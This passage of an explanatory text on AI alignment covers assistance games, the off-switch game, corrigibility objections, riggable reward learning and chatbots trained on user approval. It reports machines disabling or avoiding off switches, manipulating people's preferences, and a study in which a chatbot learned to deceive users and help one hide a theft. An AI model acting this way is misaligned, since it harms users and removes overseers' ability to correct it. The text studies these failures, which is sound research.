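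Ana's drip offers less than this machine. In Nozick's tank she would seem to be talking to her friends, while the drip gives her only pleasure. Someone who refuses the tank therefore has even more reason to refuse the drip.

Nozick didn't test whether people agreed with him, but in 2010 Felipe De Brigard tested a reversed version of his question. He asked 72 American undergraduates to imagine that they were already in the machine and could disconnect. Among those told nothing about their real lives, 54% wanted to leave. So did only 13% of those told they would wake up in a maximum-security prison, and half of those told they would wake up as a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. De Brigard concluded that people who refuse to enter the machine may mostly be attached to the life they have now, an example of status quo bias.

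With 72 people in three groups, these percentages are rough. Status quo bias also can't be the whole explanation, since about half of the first group would have left a familiar life for one they knew nothing about. But De Brigard shows that we should be careful with Nozick's intuition. If a machine asked Ana about the tank before and after she entered it, she might reasonably give different answers.

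People may also be reluctant to use Nozick's machine because they dislike tanks and wires or expect them to break, so Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven tried replacing the machine with a pill. In their experiments, 29% of people would use the classic machine, but 53% would take a pill that provided the same experiences. A pill that improved people's abilities in the real world appealed to 89%. People therefore seem to resist the machine partly because of the equipment and partly because they care about contact with reality.

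Kelly Inglis's 2021 survey is the closest to the nanny case. Inglis described a future in which everyone is connected to a machine that gives pure pleasure, with no simulated world. Only 5.3% of respondents thought this future would be good.

Hedonists, who believe that pleasure is the only thing good in itself, need not be persuaded by this. In their view, a drip that gave everyone the greatest possible pleasure forever would be a success, and the other 94.7% are wrong. Surveys show what people want or approve of, while hedonism is a claim about what is good for them. The research on wanting even gives hedonists a little support. Fischman's cocaine users wanted something that did them no apparent good, so people can want things by mistake, but it is much harder to see how they could like something by mistake.

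But the hedonist has to say that Ana's wish for real friends is also a mistake. The cases don't seem very similar. Many people with an addiction would like to be rid of their craving, and the cocaine users didn't know they were choosing the drug. Ana can know exactly what the drip would do, think about it for years, and still want her friends to exist. This difference gives a machine little reason to treat her wish as an error in her planner, though it doesn't refute hedonism.

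Hedonism also doesn't excuse the nanny's programmers. If hedonism is true, the nanny did the right thing, but by accident. Bostrom defines perverse instantiation by what the programmers intended, and few of them would have intended to put people on a dopamine drip.

### Choosing the drip and having it forced on you

A dying patient may ask for a morphine drip, and hardly anyone thinks the doctor who provides it is acting like the nanny. Some of Hindriks and Douven's participants would likewise have used the experience machine if someone had offered it. The nanny connects people to the drip without offering them a choice, whether they would have agreed or are begging it to stop.

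Whether or not Ana would be better off with the drip, one can object that nobody has the right to connect her to it against her will. A hedonistic utilitarian can't make this objection so easily, because in that theory force is wrong only if it leads to less pleasure overall, and the drip leads to as much as possible.

Respecting choice is an incomplete answer because the drug may affect later choices. According to Robinson and Berridge, repeated use of an addictive drug can make a vulnerable person's dopamine system more reactive, so that the person wants the drug more but likes it the same amount or less. The change can last for years after the person stops taking it. By their figures, 25–40% of people who try heroin become addicted. So if a machine gave Ana one dose and treated her request for another as consent, it might be relying on a desire it had created. Her answer before the first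 dose deserves more weight than that request, and an arrangement that lets her stop deserves more weight than a permanent drip, which would not.

A machine that learns only from Ana's ten evenings would have trouble discovering any of this. As with her freedom to change her mind, the record would look the same whether she hated having things forced on her or didn't mind, because she chose all ten evenings herself. To find out, the machine would have to ask her or observe how she reacts when someone else picks up the remote control.

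## Assistance games: a machine that is unsure what people want

In an assistance game, a person and a machine act together to earn a single reward, but only the person knows the reward function. The machine can do well only by giving Ana what she wants, so it benefits from finding out what that is, and she benefits from helping it. This gives the machine a reason to ask questions and Ana a reason to explain herself, which neither has when the machine only watches her evenings.

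Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues proposed this model, known as CIRL, in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) because they thought plain IRL had two faults as a way to align machines. One is that a machine might adopt the person's reward function as its own. For example, a robot that infers from watching people in the morning that they want coffee might come to want coffee itself, which wouldn't help them. This is easy to fix by giving the machine the permanent goal of earning reward for the person.

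The other fault is that IRL assumes the person acts efficiently, as if alone, and so doesn't teach the machine that is watching. Someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible won't show the robot where the spare coffee is, or what to do if the pot stays on the hotplate too long. The robot only watches, so it can't ask what the button with the steam symbol does, or practise making coffee with the person's guidance, even if the first cup is undrinkable.

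### How the game works

A CIRL game consists of:

- a set of states
- a set of actions for the person and another for the machine
- the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions
- a set of possible reward parameters θ, and a reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) that depends on the state, the person's action, the machine's action and θ
- the probability of each combination of starting state and θ
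- a discount factor γ

Chance first picks the starting state and θ. The person learns θ, while the machine knows only how likely each value was. At every step they both see the state, choose their actions and see what the other did. The best pair of policies is the one that maximises

E[Σ_t γᵗ R(s_t, a_H,t, a_R,t; θ)]

The machine doesn't observe this reward, so it has to infer θ from what the person does. For Ana, θ could be the weights she gives to pleasure and company.

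Games in which two players have different information are usually extremely hard to solve, because each player has to consider everything the other might have seen. Here the only private information is θ, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to prove that a single imaginary coordinator can replace the two players. At each step, the coordinator gives the machine an action and the person a rule, such as "call a friend if company matters more to you than pleasure, otherwise watch television". The person applies the rule to θ, and the coordinator learns about θ from what the person does.

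This turns the game into a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP in which the agent can't see the whole state. The number of hidden states is the number of ordinary states times the number of possible values of θ. Ana's game has one ordinary state and the three pairs of weights considered earlier, so it has three hidden states. The proof also shows that the machine can play optimally by tracking only the current state and the probability of each θ, rather than the whole history.

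POMDPs are still hard to solve, and the coordinator has many possible rules to consider. Using the best pair of policies also requires both players to agree on it beforehand. A programmer can install a policy in a machine but not in Ana, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave open how the two would come to coordinate.

### Teaching and demonstrating

In one example, a person and a robot make office supplies. The person goes first and makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1.

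Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she acts as though she were alone, she makes two staples, worth 1.02 to her. A robot running IRL infers that θ is below 0.5, estimates it at 0.25 and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth 1, but the robot infers that she values the two equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. An expert demonstration is therefore not always the best way to teach, even when the learner expects one.

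Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also compared expert and instructive demonstrations on a grid, where a simulated person steered a robot for half the time and the robot then acted alone from a random position. The expert went straight to the square with the highest reward and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. The instructive demonstrator also visited other good areas. Across 500 random reward functions, the robot did better on every measure after instructive demonstrations. So people who get used to such a robot will probably start teaching it, and a robot that still assumes they are acting alone will misinterpret their actions.

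*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows that a person may be unable to correct a robot that doesn't expect the person to teach it. In the paper's example, a person and a robot take turns adding blocks to a structure that needs two more. The finished shape has either both blocks at the side or one at the side and one on top. Suppose the person wants both at the side, but the robot initially gives this shape a probability of 20%.

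She puts a block at the side. This is the only correct move for the shape she wants, but one of two correct moves for the other shape, so the robot's probability for her shape rises only from 20% to 33%. The robot then puts the last block on top, which ruins her shape. Putting her own block on top would also have ruined it, so no move gets her what she wants.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac propose a robot that assumes the person chooses her moves based on how it will interpret them. It reasons that someone who wanted a block on top would have put it there herself to make her goal clear, so if she puts a block at the side, she must want both there. This robot builds the right shape whatever it believed at first. The method works only in games where each goal has its own signal and the person loses nothing by signalling. The test used two shapes and a simulated person. A real person who wanted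 a block on top but absent-mindedly started with the side would get the wrong shape. She would at least have a way to control the robot, which she doesn't have with plain IRL.

### Three principles and an off switch

Russell, one of the researchers behind CIRL, made it the basis of a general proposal in the 2019 book *Human Compatible*. Quanta Magazine lists Russell's three principles for beneficial machines, which are roughly as follows:

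1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. The machine is initially uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

This is much like Bostrom's sealed envelope, with human behaviour as the evidence about what is inside. Russell hopes uncertainty about what people want will keep such machines under control, and the main argument for this concerns the off switch.

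A machine whose goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to disable its off switch, even if nobody gave it a survival instinct, because it can't fetch coffee once it is switched off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when a machine would leave the switch alone. In the game, the machine can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for a person to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

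Suppose the plan is to connect Ana to the drip permanently. The machine assigns a 70% probability to this being worth +60 to her and a 30% probability to its being worth −100. Ana knows which value is correct. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.7 × 60 − 0.3 × 100 = 12, and switching off has a value of 0. If the machine asks Ana first and she judges correctly, she allows the drip only when it is good for her, so asking has an expected value of 0.7 × 60 = 42.

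The general formula for what the machine gains by asking someone who always judges correctly, compared with its next best option, is

gain = min{P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0]}

where U is the value of the plan to her. For the drip this is the smaller of 42 and 30, so the machine gains 30. The gain is never negative, and it is positive whenever the machine thinks that the plan could be either good or bad.

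If this machine couldn't ask, it would connect the drip, because 12 is more than 0. Ramachandran and Amir's result, that a machine can act on the mean of its possible reward functions, applies only when the machine can't learn any more before it acts. Once it can ask, the 30% chance of disaster affects its choice. The machine can learn from Ana's decision because that decision depends on what the drip is worth to her. If lightning were equally likely to hit the switch whether the drip was good or bad, the machine would learn nothing by waiting for it.

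Ana may also judge wrongly. The table shows what happens if she decides wrongly 20% of the time, and what happens if the machine is certain the drip is worth +60.

| What the machine does | Unsure, Ana always right | Unsure, Ana wrong 20% of the time | Certain of +60, Ana wrong 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connects the drip | 12 | 12 | 60 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Asks Ana | 42 | 27.6 | 48 |

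The unsure machine still asks Ana, and would keep asking until her error rate reached about 42%. The certain machine doesn't ask, because it expects that her answer could only stop it from giving a drip that is good. A machine can stop asking even without being certain. If Ana is wrong 20% of the time, it stops once it is more than 87% confident that the drip is good.

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the machine's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², then

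gain from asking = σ² × responsiveness − |μ| × P(she overrules the machine's best guess)

Responsiveness is how steeply the chance that a person allows the machine's plan rises with the plan's value to her. The machine therefore defers to her when it is very uncertain about that value and her decisions are informative. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to other patterns of error.

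Sometimes a machine should ignore its off switch. For example, a driverless car taking a toddler to nursery shouldn't let the child turn it off. In simulations, a machine was most useful when its uncertainty about what people want matched the evidence it had, and became less useful as its uncertainty grew beyond that, so designers shouldn't make a machine as uncertain as possible. Its usefulness fell faster when it had more options.

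The calculation also assumes no penalty for asking. If interrupting Ana carried a penalty of more than 15.6, the machine in the middle column would connect the drip without asking.

### If the designers make a mistake

Suppose a programmer types +100 instead of −100. The machine now assigns a 70% chance to +60 and a 30% chance to +100. It is still uncertain, but the drip is good for Ana under either value. It calculates an expected value of 72 for connecting the drip and 57.6 for asking Ana, who is wrong 20% of the time. If Ana protests, the machine treats her protest as a mistake.

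Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, analyses this kind of error. The machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, depending on what the person wants. One machine in ten has a sign error and mistakes the −50 for +54, so it always takes the risky action. The person therefore loses 50 in 5% of games, or 2.5 per game on average. Since no game can earn more than 2, she loses on average whatever she does. An off switch doesn't help, because the faulty machine ignores it.

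If the designers instead hard-code the machine to obey the switch, the person can get 0.9 on average by telling the machine to take the safe action and switching it off if it disobeys. But a faulty machine that knows about the switch may avoid situations where anyone can use it. Designers could reward the machine for shutting down, but a large reward makes even working machines switch themselves off. If the reward only makes up for what the machine loses by shutting down, the machine will still avoid the switch for any benefit, however small.

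An off switch is supposed to help when everything else has failed. Carey objects that with CIRL, the switch works only if the designers got the machine's beliefs about reward right, in which case they would need it much less. Carey would prefer shutdown to depend on something simpler, such as one small component that engineers can check thoroughly. This seems right, though Carey's own examples show that a hard-coded switch can fail too. Designers could combine CIRL with a hard-coded switch.

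*Human Control* (2023) lists conditions under which a CIRL machine will provably shut down when it should. For example, the person must never request shutdown unnecessarily, and the machine must have access to the person's observations. According to the *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), researchers disagree about whether the machine's conditional obedience is desirable. It is desirable in the toddler's car but not in Carey's game. A machine can't always distinguish these situations, since a faulty machine attributes the mistakes to its passenger.

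### Fully updated deference

MIRI raised an objection that applies even without a programming error. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* explains that a machine may defer to people because they have information about its goal that it lacks, but it would do better to learn this information by observing them. Once it has learned all it can, it has no reason to defer.

The off-switch game leaves out the option of disabling the switch, studying Ana until the machine knows what the drip is worth to her, and connecting it only if the answer is +60. The machine would expect 42 from this plan, compared with 27.6 from asking her if she is wrong 20% of the time, so it would disable the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge in *The Off-Switch Game* that other sources of information could have this effect.

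Ana seems to lose nothing if the machine learns from her correctly. The danger is that its method of learning could be wrong, which would make it confident in the wrong answer and resistant to correction. It might also start protecting itself now because it foresees that it will later stop deferring to her.

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the dispute with a machine whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. It isn't sure what that colour is, so it has a reason to ask them. But nothing they say about colours will stop it from making paperclips.

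Some uncertainty may also be impossible to resolve. If no evidence could show whether the drip is worth +60 or −100, the machine would go back to acting on the average, 12, and connect the drip.

Defenders of assistance games can reply that no rational learner would defer forever, and that people shouldn't want one to. If a machine knew what Ana wanted better than she could express it, overruling the machine would make her worse off. If so, the objection shows only that designers must choose a learning rule that leads to the right answer given enough evidence. That is difficult because Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone can't provide such a rule.

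The objection seems decisive against relying on uncertainty to make up for a bad learning rule, but weaker against using uncertainty to keep a machine cautious while people check the rule. They have less time to do so if the machine learns quickly or can already predict what it will conclude.

### When the machine knows more

In the original off-switch game, the person knows everything relevant that the machine knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. They find that the best policy may have the machine act without asking, even if the person is perfectly rational and both have the same goal.

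In their example, a person wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The machine has code written for one of the versions, and only the machine knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and the table shows what running the code is worth in each. Not running it is worth 0.

| Her system | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
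|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the machine always asks, she can't tell which code it has. On version 1.0, agreeing gives an average of −1, so she refuses. On version 2.0, it gives +2, so she agrees. The overall average is 1. If the machine instead runs code for version 1.0 without asking and asks only about code for version 2.0, she knows which code a question refers to, and the average rises to 1.75.

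Asking would work better still if the machine could tell her which code it had. She could then make every decision herself, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove in general that the machine can always defer if it can pass on everything it has observed. But when it can pass on only part of this, more communication sometimes makes the best policy less deferential. Giving the person more information or the machine less can have the same effect.

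In these results, the machine's independence benefits the person in the game on average. But she can no longer assume that a machine is faulty because it bypasses her. A machine that understood the pharmacology of the drip far better than Ana might have good reasons not to ask her, and its behavior would look much like the nanny's.

### The reverse maverick nanny

The off-switch game also assumes that Ana knows what the drip is worth to her. She may not, since the dispute over hedonism is unresolved. If her answer were no better than a coin toss, asking her would have an expected value of 0.5 × 42 − 0.5 × 30 = 6. Connecting the drip without asking would have an expected value of 12, so the machine wouldn't ask.

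The machine could also make the opposite mistake. In the "reverse maverick nanny" scenario, people conclude after centuries of philosophical progress that they do want the drip, and the machine won't let them have it. Perhaps it settled the question too early, or perhaps its designers built its uncertainty permanently into its goal, so that no later argument could affect it. The designers can't give it the right answer if they don't know it themselves.

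Wrongly connecting people to a permanent drip is worse than wrongly withholding it, because the connection is irreversible, while people without a drip can get one later. The off-switch game has only one decision, so it leaves out the value of waiting. Suppose that learning the truth after a delay and then doing the right thing is worth 42 before discounting. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, waiting beats connecting the drip now if the delay is 11 steps or fewer. A machine would wait through centuries of philosophy only if its discount factor were very close to 1, and designers usually choose that number for other reasons.

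### Building houses in Minecraft

For years researchers had solved only small assistance games, with around ten possible goals or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) tried a much larger one based on the video game Minecraft. A person builds a house on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, following one of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans, and the assistant can't see which. The assistant can also place and break blocks. Both players earn a point for each action that brings the building closer to the plan and lose one for each that takes it further away.

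With a standard reinforcement learning method, the assistant learned to do almost nothing because its early guesses were usually wrong. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous because the assistant might gain by stopping the person from building.

Their own method, AssistanceZero, extends AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go at a superhuman level by searching ahead through possible moves. AlphaZero can search because it is given the rules and what counts as winning. The assistant is given neither the plan nor the person's next action, so a neural network learns to predict both, and the search uses its predictions.

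The researchers needed a simulated person to train the assistant with. Models that chose nearly optimal actions predicted real players badly and built much faster than the players did. The best model combined imitation of five real players with some planning, and built at about the human pace. Assistants trained with the nearly optimal models did worst, as we would expect from the earlier results on misspecified models of people.

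The table compares AssistanceZero with two assistants based on imitation, all working with the best simulated person on houses that were not in the training data.

| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts what the person would do | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also imitates a human assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
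| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen real people then built the same house under four conditions, in varying orders: alone, with AssistanceZero, with the assistant that imitated a human assistant, and with an expert human player. On a five-point scale, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1, the imitating assistant's at 1.7 and the human expert's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero, and they liked how it responded to corrections. For example, if it had built the walls too high and the person broke one extra block, it would break the others.

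This experiment is good evidence that assistance games can work outside tiny examples, and the assistant responded to corrections as the theory predicts. But the participants knew exactly what they wanted, the researchers could score every block, and the assistant had no off switch to disable. The experiment therefore doesn't test the objections about wrong beliefs or fully updated deference.

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in the same way. The actions would be chat messages, and the hidden goal would be a task that a simulated user wants done. In ordinary RLHF, judges usually rate a single answer, which discourages the model from asking questions and can reward it for fooling them. An assistant rewarded at the end of the conversation would have a reason to ask what the user meant. A coding assistant whose reward depended on hidden tests would have a reason to look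 for bugs the user hadn't noticed. Someone would still have to write those tests, or choose another language model to judge the result, and the assistant could exploit any flaw in the tests or the judge.

### What a learner can guarantee

AssistanceZero has no guarantee of how close it gets to the best possible play. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient learning methods with such a guarantee, for a simpler game that repeats many times. In each round, the person has a preference and acts, and the assistant sees only that action before responding. Even a small game of this kind, with ten preferences and five actions for each player, has about 30 billion possible policy pairs.

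Their methods earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned, minus a shortfall. The average shortfall per round shrinks roughly in proportion to T^(−1/4), where T is the number of rounds, so halving it takes about 16 times as many rounds. If the two players agree on a code beforehand, halving the shortfall takes only about four times as many. The researchers also prove that no efficient method can guarantee a higher percentage in every such game, unless a widely held assumption in computer science is false.

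The 63% is a worst case, and particular games may allow much better results. But the guarantee requires the person to follow a learning algorithm too, and the assistant to see how much reward each round earned. Nobody could give Ana's machine that information at the end of her evening. The guarantee also lets the person's preferences vary from round to round, but not in response to what the assistant has done. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove fundamental limits on learning to assist someone whose preferences do respond this way.

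## Machines that change the people they learn from

In an assistance game, the person's preferences are fixed before the machine acts. Real preferences change, and a machine rewarded for satisfying them may get more reward by making them easier to satisfy. Such a machine could behave like the nanny without having pleasure as its goal. It would put people on the drip because they would then want something it could easily supply.

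### The forced-heroin example

Stuart Armstrong's 2016 post *Heroin model* describes a machine of this kind, which either forces heroin on a person or leaves the person alone. Afterwards the person might do anything from strongly seeking heroin to strongly avoiding it. A strong preference counts for 2 if the machine's action satisfies it and −2 if it doesn't, and a mild preference counts for 1 or −1.

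At first the machine knows little except that people tend to think heroin is bad. It assigns a probability of 45% to a strong dislike and 45% to a mild one. Even if the other 10% all goes to a strong liking, the expected value of forcing heroin on the person is

0.45 × (−2) + 0.45 × (−1) + 0.1 × 2 = −1.15

Leaving the person alone is worth +1.15, so the machine does that.

The machine then learns that people who have had heroin forced on them desperately seek more, while people left alone mildly avoid it. Because the machine assumes that people are rational, it can only conclude that they strongly like heroin if it has been forced on them and mildly dislike it otherwise. Forcing heroin on someone now scores 2 and leaving them alone scores 1, so the machine forces it.

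Nobody designed this machine to change people, and it treats their preferences as fixed. Its predictions are perfectly accurate, but learning to make them led it to do harm. The error is in its planner. If it had assumed that heroin makes anyone seek more heroin, whatever they wanted before, it would have inferred nothing about their preferences from the craving. It can't discover the error by watching people, because that assumption and the one it actually made predict the same behaviour.

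A reader objected that the scores of 2 and 1 can't be inferred from behaviour either. The person never chooses whether the machine forces heroin on them, so subtracting 1,000 from every outcome that follows forcing would leave all their later choices the same. Armstrong replied in *Heroin model* that the strength of the craving could be evidence of a high reward. The reader asked why it wasn't evidence that going without heroin had become terrible, and Armstrong accepted the point. The objection is correct, and it means that whether the machine forces heroin on people depends on a part of its prior that its designers may not have thought about.

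Paul Christiano made a more general objection in the comments on Armstrong's *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* (2016). In a sensible value learner, he argued, preferences are fixed before the machine's first action. A machine that accounts for its ability to make people say they like something will give their words less weight, and one that doesn't account for it has no reason to try. Jessica Taylor gave an example in which a person has a 40% chance of liking heroin, worth +5, and a 60% chance of disliking it, worth −5. Forcing heroin on the person has an expected value of −1, and the machine wouldn't learn anything extra by doing so because it expects equally honest answers either way.

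Armstrong answered that a machine can follow the rules of probability perfectly and still assume that people are always rational. If such a machine threatens someone with a gun and tells them to say they are happy, it will infer that they enjoy being threatened. Christiano's argument seems right for a machine that correctly models its influence on people and for one that doesn't model it at all. The heroin machine is neither, because it predicts exactly what heroin will make people do and is wrong only about which preferences that behavior reveals.

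### Learning that can be rigged

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, studied machines that learn a reward function while maximising it. In their main example, a child will become either a banker or a doctor, and settles the question by asking one parent. Being a banker gives a reward of 10 if banking is the right career, and being a doctor gives a reward of 1 if medicine is.

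They describe a learning process as a rule that gives each reward function a probability, based on the machine's complete history *h* of actions and observations. Let *e*(*h*) be the average of the reward functions, weighted by those probabilities. The process is unriggable if, from any point in the history onwards,

Σ_h P(h | π) × e(h)

is the same for every policy π. The machine then can't expect to push its learning in any particular direction. If the sum depends on the policy, the process is riggable. A stricter condition is that the process is uninfluenceable, which means that the right reward function depends only on facts about the world that the machine can discover but not alter.

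| What the parents would say | Type of learning | What the child's choice of parent does |
|---|---|---|
| The same thing, but the child doesn't know what | Uninfluenceable | Makes no difference |
| Either career with equal probability, independently | Unriggable but influenceable | May change the answer, in a way the child can't predict |
| Mother says banker, father says doctor, and the child knows this | Riggable | Decides the career |

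In the last case, a reward-maximising child asks the mother. Suppose asking her now carries a penalty of 1, whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 from asking the father. Asking the mother and becoming a banker scores lower under both reward functions than asking the father and becoming a banker anyway, but the child needs the mother's answer to make banking count as right. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every riggable process can lead to this kind of waste, either as it stands or after its reward functions are relabelled.

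A riggable learner may also avoid learning. In a small grid world, a simulated agent could collect money or a stethoscope, and could first visit a parent to ask which career to pursue. Until it asked, it gave each career a probability of 50%. When both parents would have said "doctor", the agent learned to avoid them and take the money. It scored this at 4.9, but the reward function that either parent would have given it scored it at −0.1. With a similar learning process, a machine that expected Ana to refuse the drip would have a reason not to ask her.

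Unriggable learning can go wrong too. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a machine plays chess as white and is rewarded if white wins, or plays as black and is rewarded if black wins. Before the toss, the machine can swap the rewards, so that it is rewarded for losing. Each reward function still has a 50% chance, so the process is unriggable. But the machine makes the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

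### Whose rating counts

In these examples the machine is mistaken about what it is learning. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows that a problem remains even when the machine knows exactly what people want at every moment and how its actions will change those wants.

They extend the MDP to a dynamic-reward MDP. It has the usual states and actions, plus a set of possible conditions θ that the person's mind could be in, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ. The transition probabilities

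T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

now say how likely each action is to lead to a new state *s′* and a new condition *θ′*. Two reward functions can rate the same event differently, so "maximise the reward" is no longer a complete instruction. Somebody has to decide which θ does the rating.

In the main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob doesn't want to see them and rates the first at −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each further one at +100. If the system adds up his ratings as he gives them, showing him conspiracy theories scores higher than doing nothing from the third step onwards. Bob's original preferences oppose showing them even after he has become a conspiracy theorist, while his new preferences always favour it.

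Ana's drip works the same way. Suppose that she rates her first evening on the drip at −20. The drip changes her, and she rates each of the next nine at +30. If the machine leaves her alone, her preferences stay as they are and she rates each evening at +2, for a total of 20. By her rating at the time, the drip earns

−20 + 9 × 30 = 250

It scores 10 × (−20) = −200 by her original rating. Even if the machine predicts all these numbers correctly, it still has to choose between them.

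Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might pick. The table applies them to Ana.

| Objective | Ratings that count | Score for the drip (left alone) | Connects the drip? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Hers on each evening | 250 (20) | Yes | Rewards changing her |
| Final reward | Hers after the last evening | 300 (20) | Yes | Ignores everything she wanted before |
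| Initial reward | Hers at the start | −200 (20) | No | Holds her to her starting preferences |
| Natural shifts | Those she would have had without the machine | −200 (20) | No | Can't help her improve on that course |
| Constrained real-time | Hers on each evening, but the machine may not alter how her preferences develop | Not allowed | No | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic | Hers on the next evening only | −20 (2) | No | Permits influence that pays at once |
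| Privileged | Those of whichever Ana the designers consider right | Depends on the choice | Depends | Somebody has to choose |
| Unanimous | Every Ana she could become must find the plan at least as good as inaction | Not allowed | No | Often allows only inaction |

Common training methods resemble the objectives that would lead a machine to connect the drip. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning on engagement come closest to real-time reward. Standard RLHF is similar to final reward, because people judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded or flattered them. Carroll and colleagues also prove that, in a simple class of these problems where a change can't be undone, a machine maximising real-time reward will always cause the change if the changed person gives higher ratings on average and the machine plans far enough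 ahead.

A machine may sometimes be right to change what someone wants. Suppose Ana is shy and the machine persuades her to join a choir. She hates the first rehearsal, gets to know people, and loves the next nine. Most people would think the machine had done her a favour, but her ratings and her original opinion of all ten evenings could be exactly the same as for the drip. The comments on *Heroin model* include a similar example, in which the machine gives someone a single sock and the person then goes looking for another. Carroll and colleagues accept that the right objective may be impossible to identify from the mathematical structure alone. To treat the choir and the drip differently, a machine would need information about how the change comes about, such as whether Ana understands what is happening and can stop.

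### Training chatbots on users' approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when developers train a chatbot to please its users. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users and rate its replies from 1 to 10. In each round, they trained the chatbot towards the best-rated sixteenth of its conversations and away from the worst-rated sixteenth, to simulate thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback.

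The simulated users wanted help with a personal problem, advice about a risky decision, a political opinion or a booking. Many of them rated bad behaviour highly. Within a few rounds, the chatbot was encouraging users to take drugs or steal, and telling them that failed bookings had succeeded. One user, a pharmacist with a gambling problem, was thinking of selling medication from work to buy lottery tickets. The chatbot called the plan clever and gave advice on hiding the theft.

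The researchers then changed most of the users seeking personal help so that they gave good ratings only for good advice. When just 2% remained susceptible, the chatbot learned to identify them from notes about their character, and behaved well with everyone else. In a version where half the users were susceptible, the only clue in the notes was that susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue, and the chatbot learned to use it. In another version, the chatbot could tell them apart only by talking to them, and it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others.

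The obvious remedies did not work well. Adding ordinary safety examples did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up 75% of the training data, though it improved the chatbot's scores on standard tests. Those tests were already poor at detecting the problem. The chatbot that targeted 2% of users scored no differently from the original model on flattery and toxic language. Williams and colleagues also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but the booking assistant stopped lying about failed bookings and instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather.

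The users were all simulated, and the researchers built the bad incentives into them. The experiment therefore shows what training can do with such users, but not how common they are. The finding about the 2% is the most worrying because it holds even with so few such users.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had a related problem with real users in April 2025, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. On 25 April it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and three days later it began withdrawing the update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

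The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal that had been keeping flattery in check. The update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured flattery. OpenAI released the update based on the users' ratings, and later called this the wrong decision.

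This is good evidence that approval can mislead a developer, but weaker evidence that the ratings caused the flattery, since several things changed at once. Later measurements suggest that user feedback is only part of the explanation. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) used three tests to measure flattery in three open models after each stage of training. Before any training on people's preferences, when the models had only learned to predict text and imitate example answers, their flattery scores were already at least 92% of what they would be afterwards. Preference training raised the score in four of nine cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

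A model that learned to flatter from examples is copying them, while the nanny searches for whatever scores highest. Yang and colleagues' results therefore make ordinary flattery look less like the nanny's failure. But the preference training in their study used prepared comparisons, so the results are weak evidence of what happens when developers add ratings from a model's own users.

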